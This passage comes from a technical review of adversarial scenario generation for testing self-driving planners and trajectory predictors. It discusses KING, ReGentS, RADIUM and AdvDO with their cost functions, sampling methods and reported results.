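For an agent behind the ego vehicle, the same formula has the opposite effect. The direction $\alpha$ is close to 180 degrees, and the distance is smallest when the agent points straight at the ego vehicle. Any deviation to the left or right produces a gradient that corrects it. The acceleration gradient also speeds the agent up, so the search drives the agent into the ego vehicle's rear bumper.

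Yin and colleagues add that such an agent is unlikely to overtake, because the gradient counteracts any move away from the ego vehicle's path. The search therefore tends to miss the more useful scenario in which a faster car passes the ego vehicle and cuts in.

A rear-end collision is still a collision, so it meets the optimizer's objective. Yin and colleagues object that the planner learns little from it. In dense traffic, a car can hardly avoid being hit from behind, especially by an adversarial agent that won't brake. Yin and colleagues also say that diffusion models guided by the same distance gradient may have these problems.

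### Three rules instead of a new cost

ReGentS keeps KING's approach and adds three rules:

- **Cars ahead.** The search cancels the update to an agent's steering if the agent is ahead of the ego vehicle and turned towards the side on which it is already offset, for more than a set share of the timesteps. At each timestep, the rule compares the agent's direction from the ego vehicle with the difference between their headings. It applies only if both angles are within 22.5 degrees of the ego vehicle's heading. The agent can still brake or accelerate.
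- **Cars behind.** The search excludes any car that spends most of the original scene inside a 45-degree wedge behind the ego vehicle, 22.5 degrees to either side of its axis.
- **Static cars.** The search excludes every car that is static in the original scene.

The rule for cars ahead comes closest to fixing the search. It blocks steering updates that would reduce the distance without making a collision more likely. But it also stops the agent from steering towards the ego vehicle, so the car ahead will most likely attack by braking.

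A tester could instead correct the direction by changing the cost, for example by replacing the straight-line distance between the cars with the sum of their lengthwise and sideways gaps. For a car ahead with a small heading error, the sideways gap would then dominate the steering gradient and turn the car towards the ego vehicle's line.

The rule for cars behind filters out collisions that aren't worth finding, but it does not correct the gradient. It also removes some useful attackers. A car in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side, is inside the wedge whenever it is more than about 8.5 metres behind. If it stays there for most of the recording, the search can't use it to overtake and cut in.

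Excluding static cars removes the most common form of the minimum trap but leaves the hard minimum in place. The search can still fix on a nearby moving car, such as one driving alongside with no good way to cause a crash. A soft minimum over the agents would share the gradient with the other candidates. Excluding static cars also prevents the search from generating scenarios where a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle, a real hazard that a planner should handle.

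None of the three rules deals with the average over time or with limited diversity, which Yin and colleagues also list as a bias of the search. Diversity is limited because the trajectory found for a chosen attacker depends only on the optimizer and its settings.

### The test on 200 scenes

Yin and colleagues tested KING and ReGentS on 200 scenes from the dataset's validation set. Each search ran Adam for up to 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Both methods used the exact gradient, so "KING" here means KING's cost function with that gradient, not the direct-path search that Hanselmann and colleagues recommended, which takes less computation. The success rate is the share of initially collision-free scenes in which the search caused a collision.

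| | Original scenes | KING | ReGentS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | – | 48.99% | 60.40% |
| Collision rate, all 200 scenes | 25.50% | 59.00% | 69.50% |
| Route completion | 88.05% | 73.68% | 71.06% |
| Driving score | 74.20 | 56.19 | 50.78 |

The ego vehicle drove through 149 of the original scenes without a collision. KING caused a collision in 73 of these scenes and ReGentS in 90. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty if the two methods had run on separate sets of scenes. They ran on the same scenes, which usually makes a comparison more reliable, but the evidence that ReGentS causes more collisions is only moderate.

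The success rate rose even though excluding cars behind the ego vehicle removes many easy collisions and the static-car rule further limits the choice of attackers. The rules' other effects must have more than made up for this. Yin and colleagues tested all three rules together, so the results don't show which helped most.

The examples suggest how the rules change the attacks. In one scene, KING steers its attacker into a third car despite a penalty meant to keep them apart, while ReGentS makes the same car slow down steadily. In another, KING produces a rear-end collision, while ReGentS chooses a different car, which collides while merging. In a third, ReGentS ignores a stopped car and sends an oncoming one head-on into the ego vehicle. That collision may be no easier to avoid than a rear-end one, and both kinds count equally toward the success rate. Unlike Hanselmann and colleagues, Yin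 and colleagues didn't check whether the scenarios were solvable.

KING's success rate was about 80% in CARLA. Yin and colleagues interpret the drop to 49% as a sign of how hard recorded traffic is for the method. The distance gradient's faults probably account for part of the drop, but the rollouts are also shorter, at 8 seconds instead of 20, and the planner, learning rate and starting traffic are different.

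### A weak driver under attack

The planner drove poorly in the unaltered scenes, colliding in 25.50% of them. The recorded drivers' own trajectories show a collision in about 0.6% of Waymax scenes, mostly because of noise in the data. A driving policy trained by reinforcement learning in *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire et al., 2025) collided in 1.74% of validation scenes. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), three policies collided in 0.43% to 4.32% of scenes, although the other cars in that test could brake for them.

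Some of the planner's collisions were probably not its fault because, according to Waymo's *Waymax* page, replayed cars don't react to what the ego vehicle does. One of Charraut and colleagues' policies, trained to imitate human drivers, collided in 13.14% of scenes but was at fault in only 4.49%. Even so, a planner that crashes in a quarter of ordinary scenes is probably easy to attack, and a better one might avoid many of the 90 collisions that ReGentS caused.

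Charraut and colleagues later added ReGentS to their software and show one scene in which it attacks their best policy. The policy steers off its path to avoid the adversarial agent, then returns to the centre of its lane. They did not measure a success rate. They report that ReGentS does not apply to most of the dataset's scenes, for example because the cars are waiting at a red light or no other agent is near the ego vehicle. A tester would first have to select suitable scenes, and any success rate would depend on that selection.

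Yin and colleagues suggest that ReGentS's scenarios would be useful for fine-tuning planners, but they report no retraining result. It remains untested whether more orderly attacks on recorded traffic make better training data than KING's scenarios did in CARLA. Yin and colleagues also leave open whether a scenario optimized against one planner would make another fail. They released their code but were not permitted to release their trained planner, so anyone repeating their test must first train a new copy.

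## RADIUM: sampling many failures instead of descending to one

A single run of KING or ReGentS finds at most one collision. The search starts from the original traffic and follows the gradient of the cost, so repeating it with the same settings produces the same collision. If the ego vehicle could crash either because a car ahead brakes or because a car alongside cuts in, the search moves towards whichever collision the gradient leads to and does not explore the other. It may also stop at a local optimum that is not a collision, as L-BFGS tended to do in KING.

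A single collision shows that a planner can fail but provides little data for retraining it. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) argue in *RADIUM* that a policy retrained on too few kinds of failure overfits to them. Their method draws a population of failures from a probability distribution and repairs the policy between draws. It builds on *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023), which tested the idea on drone formations, power grids and other systems, but not on road traffic.

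### A distribution over failures

Let $\phi$ be the parameters that determine how the other cars drive, $\theta$ the weights of the driving policy, and $J(\theta, \phi)$ the cost of the resulting rollout. A high cost here means that things went badly for the ego vehicle, the reverse of KING's convention. A prior $p_0(\phi)$ describes how likely each behaviour is in ordinary traffic. Dawson and Fan sampled from

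$$p(\phi \mid \theta) \propto p_0(\phi)\, e^{J(\theta, \phi)}.$$

RADIUM adds a threshold $J^*$, above which a rollout counts as a failure:

$$p_{\text{failure}}(\phi; \theta) \propto p_0(\phi)\, e^{-[J^* - J(\theta, \phi)]_+}.$$

The bracket is an exponential linear unit, which equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and $e^z - 1$ otherwise. The two formulas treat safe rollouts alike but differ for severe failures. The table gives the factor by which each formula multiplies the prior, relative to a rollout exactly at the threshold.

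| Cost relative to threshold | 2023 formula | RADIUM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 below | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 3 below | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| At threshold | 1 | 1 |
| 3 above | 20 | 2.6 |
| 10 above | 22,000 | 2.7 |

Under the 2023 formula, a violent enough crash can outweigh almost any implausibility. In RADIUM, exceeding the threshold multiplies the density by at most 2.7, so the prior matters most among failures. If the prior for an acceleration is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², an acceleration of 3 m/s² has 1.1% of the density of no acceleration. The sampler will therefore rarely produce it if a gentler one also causes a crash.

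KING's cost has no such term, and only its starting point and penalties keep the driving ordinary. However, someone has to specify the prior, which Dawson and Fan list as a notable limitation.

The scale of the cost also affects how many of RADIUM's samples are failures. Suppose 4.4% of ordinary scenarios end in failure and every safe one falls short of the threshold by 1. Between 11% and 25% of the samples would then be failures. If the safe scenarios fell short by 10, nearly every sample would be a failure.

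Separate clusters of failures are hard to sample, because a sampler that moves in small steps has to cross the safe region between them. RADIUM therefore multiplies the bracket by a factor $\tau$ that rises over $N$ rounds:

$$\tau_i = 1 - e^{-\alpha i / N}.$$

Tempering gradually raises $\tau$ from 0, where the sampler draws ordinary traffic, toward 1, where it concentrates on failures. Over 50 rounds with the published value of $\alpha = 5$, $\tau$ passes one half in round 7 and reaches 0.92 by round 25, so most of the exploration has to happen in the first few rounds. It is unclear how much the schedule contributes, since Dawson and Fan found that none of their problems needed tempering to converge.

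### One step of the sampler

RADIUM's gradient-based version uses the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. Each step starts from the current parameters $\phi$ and proposes

$$\phi' = \phi + \epsilon \nabla \log p(\phi) + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 2\epsilon I).$$

The gradient moves the proposal towards likelier failures, and the noise $\eta$ moves it in a random direction. The algorithm then simulates the proposal and accepts it with probability

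$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(\phi')\, q(\phi \mid \phi')}{p(\phi)\, q(\phi' \mid \phi)}\right), \qquad q(b \mid a) \propto e^{-\lVert b - a - \epsilon \nabla \log p(a) \rVert^2 / 4\epsilon}.$$

If the sampler rejects the proposal, it keeps the old parameters. The $q$ terms compare how likely the sampler is to propose a move with how likely it is to propose the reverse move. They correct for the gradient's influence on the proposals, so that in the long run the samples follow $p$ instead of concentrating at its peaks.

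With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a single step is mostly noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.14 in each parameter, and the gradient moves a parameter that far only where the slope is about 14. But random steps partly cancel while steps along a steady slope add up, so over 100 accepted steps a slope of 1.4 is enough to match the noise.

Setting the gradient to zero turns the proposal into $\phi + \eta$, cancels the two $q$ terms, and reduces the acceptance probability to $\min(1, p(\phi')/p(\phi))$. This is random-walk Metropolis, which RADIUM uses as its gradient-free version. The two versions share the target distribution, the noise and the acceptance rule, so comparing them comes close to isolating how much the gradient helps.

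Only the gradient-based version ends with "quenching", a few final rounds of gradient descent without noise. Both versions use the same step size, although the best step size for one may not suit the other.

### Alternating attack and repair

Unlike KING's fine-tuning, RADIUM needs no expert to imitate. It samples new policy weights from a second distribution, which favours low costs on the current failures $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ and closeness to the original weights $\theta_0$:

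$$p_{\text{repair}}(\theta) \propto p_0(\theta; \theta_0)\, e^{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i [J(\theta, \phi_i) - J^*]_+}.$$

Each round samples repaired policies and then failures that attack them, so the attacks never lag far behind the policy. The method does not separately test whether a failure was avoidable, but a repaired policy that survives the same behaviour from the other cars proves that the scenario is solvable.

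Dawson and colleagues present a theorem that gives a formula for the final distribution of policies this alternation produces, which favours policies that rarely fail. The proof treats the two steps as a Gibbs sampler, which draws each variable in turn given the other. This requires the distributions sampled in the two steps to be conditionals of one joint distribution.

In general no such joint distribution exists, because the attack step favors higher costs and the repair step favors lower ones. Suppose the ego vehicle chooses the left or right gap, the other car blocks one of them, and all four combinations are equally likely beforehand. Let the cost be 1 above the threshold if the ego vehicle chooses the blocked gap and 1 below it otherwise. With the simplified bracket used in the proof, which is zero for negative values, the chosen gap is the blocked one 73% of the time under the attack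 step and 27% under the repair step. No joint distribution can match both percentages, so the formula is better read as a heuristic than as a guarantee.

### The highway and the intersection

RADIUM's simulation study includes two driving tasks, in which the ego vehicle must overtake two other vehicles on a highway or get through an intersection with crossing traffic and no signals. The parameters $\phi$ describe the other vehicles' actions, with 20 numbers for the highway task and 30 for the intersection task. KING's search used 160 numbers for each car.

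The policy is a neural network with about 64,000 weights. It receives its vehicle's speed and a front-camera image with colour and depth, so the full gradient has to pass through the renderer. CARLA doesn't provide that gradient. Dawson and colleagues wrote their own simulator and a basic ray-tracing renderer that describes shapes with smooth mathematical functions. This lets the gradient follow the indirect path for a camera-based policy, but the scenes are visually much simpler than CARLA's.

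They compared several ways of producing failures and repairing the policy:

- Gradient descent with adversarial counterexamples alternates between worsening the failures and improving the policy. They cite KING as an example of this approach, although KING omits the indirect path.
- Learning to Collide searches for failures with REINFORCE, a black-box reinforcement learning method.
- The two versions of RADIUM differ in whether they use the gradient.

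A third baseline, gradient descent with a fixed set of random counterexamples, appears only in the tasks without cameras. In the tasks with cameras, the unrepaired policy serves as the baseline instead, because the initial driving policies had already trained on randomly varied scenarios.

Every method had the same number of samples. The test used 1,000 scenarios drawn from the prior, so it measures safety under ordinary variation rather than under a new attack. Dawson and colleagues plot the failure rates and costs after repair but do not give the values. They describe the pattern for all the camera tasks together, including drone flight and grasping. Gradient descent's failure rates were no lower than those of Learning to Collide. Both versions of RADIUM had low failure rates, and the gradient-based version did better on some tasks.

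They suspect that gradient descent suffered from poor gradients where one object hides another in the image. The acceptance step gives RADIUM some protection, because it can reject a huge step caused by such a gradient. KING's direct path would have avoided using the renderer's gradient, but they did not test it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how RADIUM compares with KING when KING is used as Hanselmann and colleagues recommend.

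Differentiation also slowed the simulation, increasing the time for one rollout from 0.70 to 1.72 seconds on the highway and from 2.22 to 6.65 seconds at the intersection. In the same computing time, the gradient-free version could have run about 2.5 times as many highway rollouts and three times as many at the intersection. Comparing the two versions at equal sample counts therefore favours the gradient-based one, and the published comparison does not show that gradients are worth the extra computing time in driving.

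The abstract's best-known figures, "up to 10x lower cost" and up to half as many iterations as gradient-free methods, are not evidence about driving either, because Dawson and Fan reported them in 2023, before the work included any road traffic.

The abstract's third figure, a fivefold gain in robustness, does come from driving. Dawson and colleagues trained another policy for the highway task and ran it on a one-tenth-scale car. Repair cut its failure rate from 4.4% to 0.6% in 1,000 simulated trials, and from 25% to 5% in 20 hardware trials. The improvement in simulation is clear. On hardware, there were five failures before repair and one after, and chance alone would produce a difference that large almost one time in five.

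The gap between simulation and hardware is more certain. A policy with a true failure rate of 4.4% would fail five or more times in only about one of every 700 sets of 20 trials. Two of RADIUM's authors have since worked on this problem with researchers at NVIDIA. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats the system under test as a black box and uses a lightweight simulation only to predict which resource-intensive tests are likely to fail. In the paper's planning task, the lightweight test is open loop and the resource-intensive one is closed loop.

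Repaired policies may also be safer partly because they are more cautious. In one highway example, the repaired policy avoids a risky overtake, although overtaking was the task. The study reports failure rates and costs but does not separately report how often the ego vehicle still passes the other cars.

### Does the convergence theorem apply to driving?

Dawson and colleagues also prove that the gradient-based sampler gets close to its target distribution in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The theorem assumes that the slope of the cost changes at a rate of at most $L$ and that, outside a ball of radius $R$, the log of the prior curves downwards at a rate of at least $m$. It also requires $m$ to exceed $L$, so that far from ordinary traffic the prior outweighs any bumps in the cost.

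The first condition is doubtful in a driving simulator. The slope can change abruptly when a car disappears behind another in the camera image, or when the policy switches from going first to giving way. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that smoothness is hard to verify and does not hold for rigid contact. They note that blurring the scene helps with the renderer, but blurring does not smooth the policy's decisions.

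The third condition is restrictive even for a smooth cost. In the near miss computed by hand earlier, the greatest curvature of the cost is $3^2 + 2^2 + 1^2 = 14$. A Gaussian prior on the accelerations satisfies $m > L$ only if its standard deviation is below 0.27 m/s². With a prior this narrow, the standard deviation of the adversarial agent's final position is less than 1 metre, and at most about 0.2% of ordinary scenarios end in a collision.

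A Gaussian prior causes a deeper problem. Its log curves downwards at the same rate everywhere, so if that rate exceeds $L$, the log of the target distribution also curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak. The theorem then applies only where there is one cluster of failures, and simple gradient ascent would find its peak.

A prior with a flat middle allows several peaks, but then the constant in the bound becomes enormous. The proof uses a bound from *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2018) that contains the factor $e^{40LR^2}$, which is about $2 \times 10^{17}$ when $LR^2 = 1$. The theorem also gives no matching lower bound for random-walk Metropolis, so it does not prove that the gradient speeds up the search.

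Ma and colleagues construct cost functions with exponentially many small dips, only one of which contains the lowest point. They prove that for any method that queries the function and its derivatives, the number of queries needed to find that dip grows exponentially with the number of variables. Sampling is easier because a tiny dip holds little probability, so the samples can be accurate without visiting it. But if a tester sharpens the distribution until it concentrates on the worst point, sampling also needs exponentially many queries. RADIUM can therefore miss a severe failure that requires very precise timing, just as gradient descent can.

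### Restarts and added noise

The simplest alternative is to run gradient descent several times from different starting traffic. If a fraction $q$ of the starting points leads to a particular failure, $k$ independent restarts find it with probability $1 - (1-q)^k$. For ten restarts, this probability is about 65% when $q = 0.1$ but only about 10% when $q = 0.01$. Restarts need no prior and can run in parallel.

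The 2023 experiments test this idea, because their gradient-descent baseline used a population of five or ten failures and the same sample budget as the sampler. On the formation and power-grid tasks, the baseline wrongly indicated that all predicted failures had been repaired, while random tests still showed a long tail of high costs. It did find useful failures on a hide-and-seek task with robots. No comparable test exists for KING's traffic, where most searches already succeed from a single start, so a few restarts might be enough.

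Samplers also depend on restarts. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) run many chains of samples from different starting points because a single chain may stay in one cluster of failures. They use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient for many small steps before each sample is accepted or rejected. For a lunar lander with several isolated kinds of failure, they used black-box optimization to choose the starting points.

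Their driving test supports gradient-based sampling more clearly than RADIUM's does. A car that follows the Intelligent Driver Model approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and the sampler changes the pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. Of 20,000 samples, 78% ended in a collision, compared with 17% for particle Gibbs, a black-box sampler that took the same 40 minutes. Random sampling took three minutes, and 0.05% of its samples ended in a collision.

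The gradient-based sampler also found collisions in which the pedestrian changed course, while the black-box methods found only those caused by sensor noise. Some of the additional collisions were uninformative because the pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped. The gradient was also smoother and took less computation than in RADIUM's tasks, because the driver was rule-based and there was no camera.

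Adding noise to ordinary gradient descent takes even less computation. The Langevin algorithm without its acceptance step does this, using noise whose variance is proportional to the step size. The samples no longer follow the target distribution exactly, but that may not matter to a tester who only wants varied failures. The noise can move the search out of a shallow local optimum, though rarely across a wide safe region.

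Leaving out the acceptance step saves few rollouts, because the next gradient step has to simulate the new point anyway. The sampler no longer stays in place after a rejection, but it loses its protection against exploding gradients. A tester would then need to clip the gradients, as Hanselmann and colleagues did for the indirect path.

Other researchers train a failure generator that needs no gradient from the simulator. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) uses a diffusion model, which typically takes hours of computation. If a tester can differentiate the planner, a few restarts take much less computation and are the sensible first attempt.

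## AdvDO: attacking a planner through the trajectories it reads

AIM-BEV and TransFuser predict the ego vehicle's future positions directly from an image or sensor data. In many other self-driving systems, a tracker records the recent positions of surrounding cars, a trajectory predictor forecasts where each car will go, and a planner chooses a path that avoids the forecast positions. A wrong forecast can make even a competent planner brake unnecessarily or pull out in front of another car.

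*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) searches for driving that causes such wrong forecasts. Like KING, it optimizes accelerations and steering through a bicycle model. But its gradient also passes through the predictor, and its objective has no term that draws the adversarial agent towards the ego vehicle.

### Causing a crash without aiming for one

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2022) gives the example of a car driving alongside the ego vehicle in the next lane. By straying at most half a metre from its original path, the car raises the forecast's average sideways error from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, so it appears to be changing lanes. Under the planning logic of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the ego vehicle would brake at 12 m/s² to let it in. The other car never leaves its lane, but the braking could cause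 a vehicle behind the ego vehicle to hit it.

An attack can also hide a real manoeuvre. In another AdvDO example, a car moves into the ego vehicle's lane, but its altered approach delays the planner's warning by 2.5 seconds. Because predictors model how cars influence each other, the adversarial agent's driving can also cause a wrong forecast for a third car, which the ego vehicle then hits. Cao and colleagues found that attacks affected other cars' forecasts less than the adversarial agent's own.

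Let $X(u)$ be the history that the agent's controls $u$ produce, $\hat{Y}^t$ its forecast position at future timestep $t$, and $Y^t$ its recorded position. Written as a cost to minimize, AdvDO's objective is

$$C_{\text{pred}} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert Y^t - \hat{Y}^t(X(u)) \rVert.$$

KING's cost falls when two cars get closer. This one falls when the forecast gets worse, wherever the ego vehicle is. By the chain rule, its gradient is

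$$\frac{dC_{\text{pred}}}{du} = \frac{\partial C_{\text{pred}}}{\partial \hat{Y}} \, \frac{\partial \hat{Y}}{\partial X} \, \frac{\partial X}{\partial u}.$$

The last factor comes from the vehicle model and the middle one from the predictor. The gradient therefore follows the indirect path into the ego vehicle's software but stops before the planner, so the planner does not have to be differentiable.

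The search doesn't distinguish dangerous forecast errors from harmless ones. A forecast that wrongly places a car five metres further from the ego vehicle's lane scores better than one that wrongly places it two metres into the lane, although only the second would make the planner brake. Zhang and colleagues partly solve this with objectives that reward errors in a chosen direction, such as left or backwards.

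### What half-second gaps conceal

Zhang and colleagues changed the recorded positions directly, by up to one metre. One of their datasets was nuScenes, which contains recordings of city driving with two positions per second. The predictor receives four positions and forecasts the next twelve, which cover six seconds. To keep the motion realistic, Zhang and colleagues required speeds, accelerations and changes in acceleration to stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average.

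Such limits depend on accelerations computed from sparse positions. The usual estimate uses three successive positions:

$$a_t \approx \frac{p_{t+1} - 2p_t + p_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

When positions are recorded every half second, a single position that is off by 2.5 metres can produce an apparent acceleration of 20 m/s². Cao and colleagues report that the largest acceleration in nuScenes exceeds 20 m/s², while a top sports car reaches about 10 m/s². Limits based on these extremes would permit motion that no car can perform. The estimate also averages over each gap, so a car could brake and accelerate violently between two recorded positions without exceeding the limit.

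Zhang and colleagues used limits well below 20 m/s². For nuScenes, their rule gives 2.55 m/s² along the direction of travel and 0.94 m/s² sideways. The sideways limit is too loose at low speed, because sideways acceleration equals curvature times speed squared. At 1 m/s, it allows a turning radius of about 1.1 metres, which is far too tight for a car. When Cao and colleagues ran this attack, 9% to 14% of its trajectories exceeded their curvature limit.

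Much of the attack's apparent strength depended on unrealistic motion. Against AgentFormer, a predictor that also receives a road map, the attack raised the average forecast error from 1.83 metres to 2.34 metres with its original limits, but only to 1.88 metres with limits based on real vehicles.

### Rebuilding the drive between recorded positions

AdvDO first reconstructs a plausible drive from the sparse positions:

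1. It connects the recorded positions with straight lines and places extra points along them.
2. It runs the bicycle model in reverse to find the speed, heading, acceleration and curvature at each point.
3. It adjusts the accelerations and curvatures for five steps with Adam, so that the bicycle model passes close to the recorded positions while a penalty discourages values outside a car's physical range.

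The last step is necessary because the straight lines produce sudden changes in speed. A car that covers 5 metres in one half-second and 5.5 metres in the next appears to jump from 10 to 11 m/s where the lines meet. If the extra points are a tenth of a second apart, that is an acceleration of 10 m/s², although the driver probably sped up gently over the whole second. The reconstruction spreads the change over more time. It may not match what the driver did, since many smooth trajectories pass through the same four positions, but it gives the attack a feasible starting point.

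### Optimizing through the predictor

The attack minimizes

$$C_{\text{pred}} + 0.3\, C_{\text{near}} + 0.1\, C_{\text{dev}} + \gamma\, C_{\text{dyn}}.$$

The collision term $C_{\text{near}}$ averages $1/(1+d_i)$ over the other road users, where $d_i$ is the distance to road user $i$. It pushes the adversarial agent away from them, the opposite effect to KING's collision cost. The closeness term $C_{\text{dev}}$ grows with the agent's distance in metres from its original path, and $C_{\text{dyn}}$ penalizes implausible dynamics.

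The last two terms use the function $z - \sigma(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Cao and colleagues call it soft clipping, but its slope is at least three quarters everywhere, so even small departures from the original path are penalized. In $C_{\text{dyn}}$, $z$ is 0 at a quantity's lower limit and 1 at its upper limit. As published, the term keeps decreasing as the quantity drops below its lower limit, which would reward excessive braking, so the optimizer also needs hard limits.

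AdvDO optimizes the controls with projected gradient descent. In each of 30 iterations, it runs the bicycle model and the predictor, backpropagates the cost, takes a gradient step, and moves any out-of-range control to the nearest allowed value. This last step is simple because each acceleration and curvature has its own range. Limits are harder to enforce on positions, since moving one position changes the accelerations around it. Zhang and colleagues, who perturbed positions directly, had to shrink the entire perturbation whenever any part of it broke a limit.

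Many predictors also draw random numbers to produce several possible futures, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to AdvDO, replaced the random draw with its most likely value during the search. The resulting attack was stronger than two alternatives that targeted only part of the predictor.

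A single wrong forecast may do little harm if the planner receives a better one half a second later. AdvDO therefore sums its attack objective over several consecutive forecasts, six in the closed-loop tests. Each position then belongs to several overlapping histories, so the same small detour has to spoil all the forecasts. On Apolloscape, another set of city recordings, Zhang and colleagues found that their attack raised the average error by 239% when it targeted one forecast, but by only 142% when it targeted every forecast over three seconds.

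To check whether the altered driving looked lawful, Cao and colleagues showed five licensed drivers 50 trajectories on a map. On average, they judged that 4.4% of the trajectories broke traffic rules. That rate is low, but a car can obey the rules and still drive in a way no human would.

### How much of the error is the predictor's fault?

Cao and colleagues report that the attack increases general measures of prediction error by more than 50%, and measures that give more weight to errors affecting the ego vehicle's plan by 37%. They tested two versions of the attack on AgentFormer and Trajectron++, another neural predictor. One version leaves the agent's state unchanged at the start of the history, and the other does so at the current time. The table gives the average distance between forecast and recorded positions.

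| Predictor | No attack | Current state fixed | Starting state fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 m | 2.23 m | 3.39 m |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 m | 2.54 m | 3.81 m |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 m | 2.48 m | 3.20 m |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 m | 2.49 m | 3.58 m |

The attack is much stronger when it can change the current state. *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* (Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues, 2024) found that Trajectron++ and AgentFormer are both sensitive almost entirely to the latest position and velocity. Trajectron++ uses them as the starting point for its own vehicle model, and AgentFormer adds its forecast to the current position. Any change to the current state therefore moves the whole forecast.

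A forecast that moves with the car may still be correct. Suppose the attack makes a car gain 0.5 m/s over the 1.5 seconds of its history, which shifts its position by less than 40 centimetres. If the car keeps its new speed and the predictor forecasts this correctly, the forecast will be on average about 2 metres ahead of the original one over the next six seconds. AdvDO counts this difference as error because it compares the forecast with the recording, in which the car was slower. At about 2 metres, it is larger than the 1.56 metres that the stronger attack added to AgentFormer's error.

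Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious version of this objection. Suppose an adversarial agent is about to turn left, and the search changes only its past to make it appear to be going straight on. With that altered past, the agent may arrive too fast or too far over to make the turn. The forecast that it will go straight on is then correct, but it is scored as a large error because it is compared with the recorded left turn.

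They therefore optimized the car's past and future controls together and kept the altered future close to the recorded path. They tested Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns that 16 people had driven in a simulator. The average error was 0.115 metres without an attack, 1.030 metres when the attack constrained only the past, and 0.250 metres when it also constrained the future. The future constraint removed about 85% of the added error. Some of this drop may be due to a smaller attack, because the largest shift in the car's past position also fell, from 84 to 15 centimetres on average.

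The version of AdvDO that keeps the current state fixed largely avoids the problem, because the car can still continue exactly as recorded. It raised the average error by 15% to 32%, compared with 70% to 85% for the stronger version. The smaller figures are the better estimate of how much AdvDO can mislead these predictors. However, this version does not work for consecutive forecasts, because the current position in one forecast becomes part of the history in the next.

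Schumann and colleagues also tried an attack that, like KING, aims for a collision. It steers the agent's future path into the ego vehicle while keeping the forecast close to the original, harmless one. About 72% of these paths hit the ego vehicle's recorded path within the 1.2-second forecast. But the attack hardly had to deceive the predictor. The largest shift in the agent's past path averaged about 7 centimetres, and the forecast error stayed near its normal level. The result mainly shows that a driver who has behaved normally can still choose to crash, which no predictor can rule out from past motion alone.

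### Effects on two planners

Cao and colleagues attacked two planners in 150 nuScenes scenes to test whether bad forecasts cause bad driving. The first planner is rule-based and stays near the centre of its lane. The second samples possible paths and follows one using model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimizes a short sequence of controls. They ran each planner in open loop, where it followed a single six-second plan, and in closed loop, where it replanned every half second.

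| | Rule-based planner | MPC planner |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, open loop | 26 | 10 |
| Collisions, closed loop | 12 | 7 |
| Off-road events, open loop | – | 43 |
| Off-road events, closed loop | – | 23 |

Replanning roughly halved the rule-based planner's collisions and the MPC planner's off-road events. The rule-based planner can't leave the road, but it also can't swerve around an oncoming car, which helps explain why it had more collisions. In closed loop, the MPC planner left the road about three times as often as it hit something. A search that minimizes the distance between cars would not target these off-road failures.

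The gradients passed through the predictor but not either planner. The cost contained no planning term, so the search could not favour the forecast errors that would most disturb a particular planner. This may be one reason only 8% of closed-loop scenes ended in a collision under the rule-based planner and 5% under the MPC planner.

Cao and colleagues don't report how often the planners failed in the same scenes without an attack. The other cars replayed their recorded motion, so some crashes may have happened only because those cars could not brake, as in the AETHER tests. In one AdvDO example, a false forecast makes the ego vehicle stop, and a car hits it from behind. The counts therefore show that the attack can contribute to crashes, but not how many it caused.

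Most of these scenarios are probably still solvable. The adversarial agent stays close to its recorded path, so the path the human driver took in the recording usually remains safe. None of the studies of predictors checked this directly.

### Retraining the predictor

Adversarial training adds attacked trajectories to the predictor's training data. Adversarial training with AdvDO's attacks reduced AgentFormer's average error under attack from 3.39 to 2.54 metres, removing 54% of the error the attack had added. However, the miss rate in unaltered traffic, meaning the share of forecasts that missed by too much, rose from 28.2% to 35.1%. Training with Zhang and colleagues' position attack did worse on both measures, with an error under attack of 2.81 metres and a miss rate of 37.8%. This supports the argument that unrealistic attacks make poor training data.

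The follow-up study achieved a better balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy by training on attacked and ordinary data together and adding varied trajectories from a bicycle model. Under attacks of up to half a metre, AgentFormer's error fell from 5.09 to 2.73 metres, while its error on ordinary data rose by only about 3%. In closed-loop tests with an MPC planner, the original predictor led to ten collisions under attack and the retrained one led to none.

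The ten avoided collisions suggest that the forecasts, and not just the replayed traffic, helped cause the collisions. But this study's attacks moved positions without using a vehicle model, so they were stronger than any a real car could carry out. When positions could move by at most one metre, the original AgentFormer's error was 8.57 metres under these attacks and 3.34 metres under attacks that also obeyed the limits of Zhang and colleagues.

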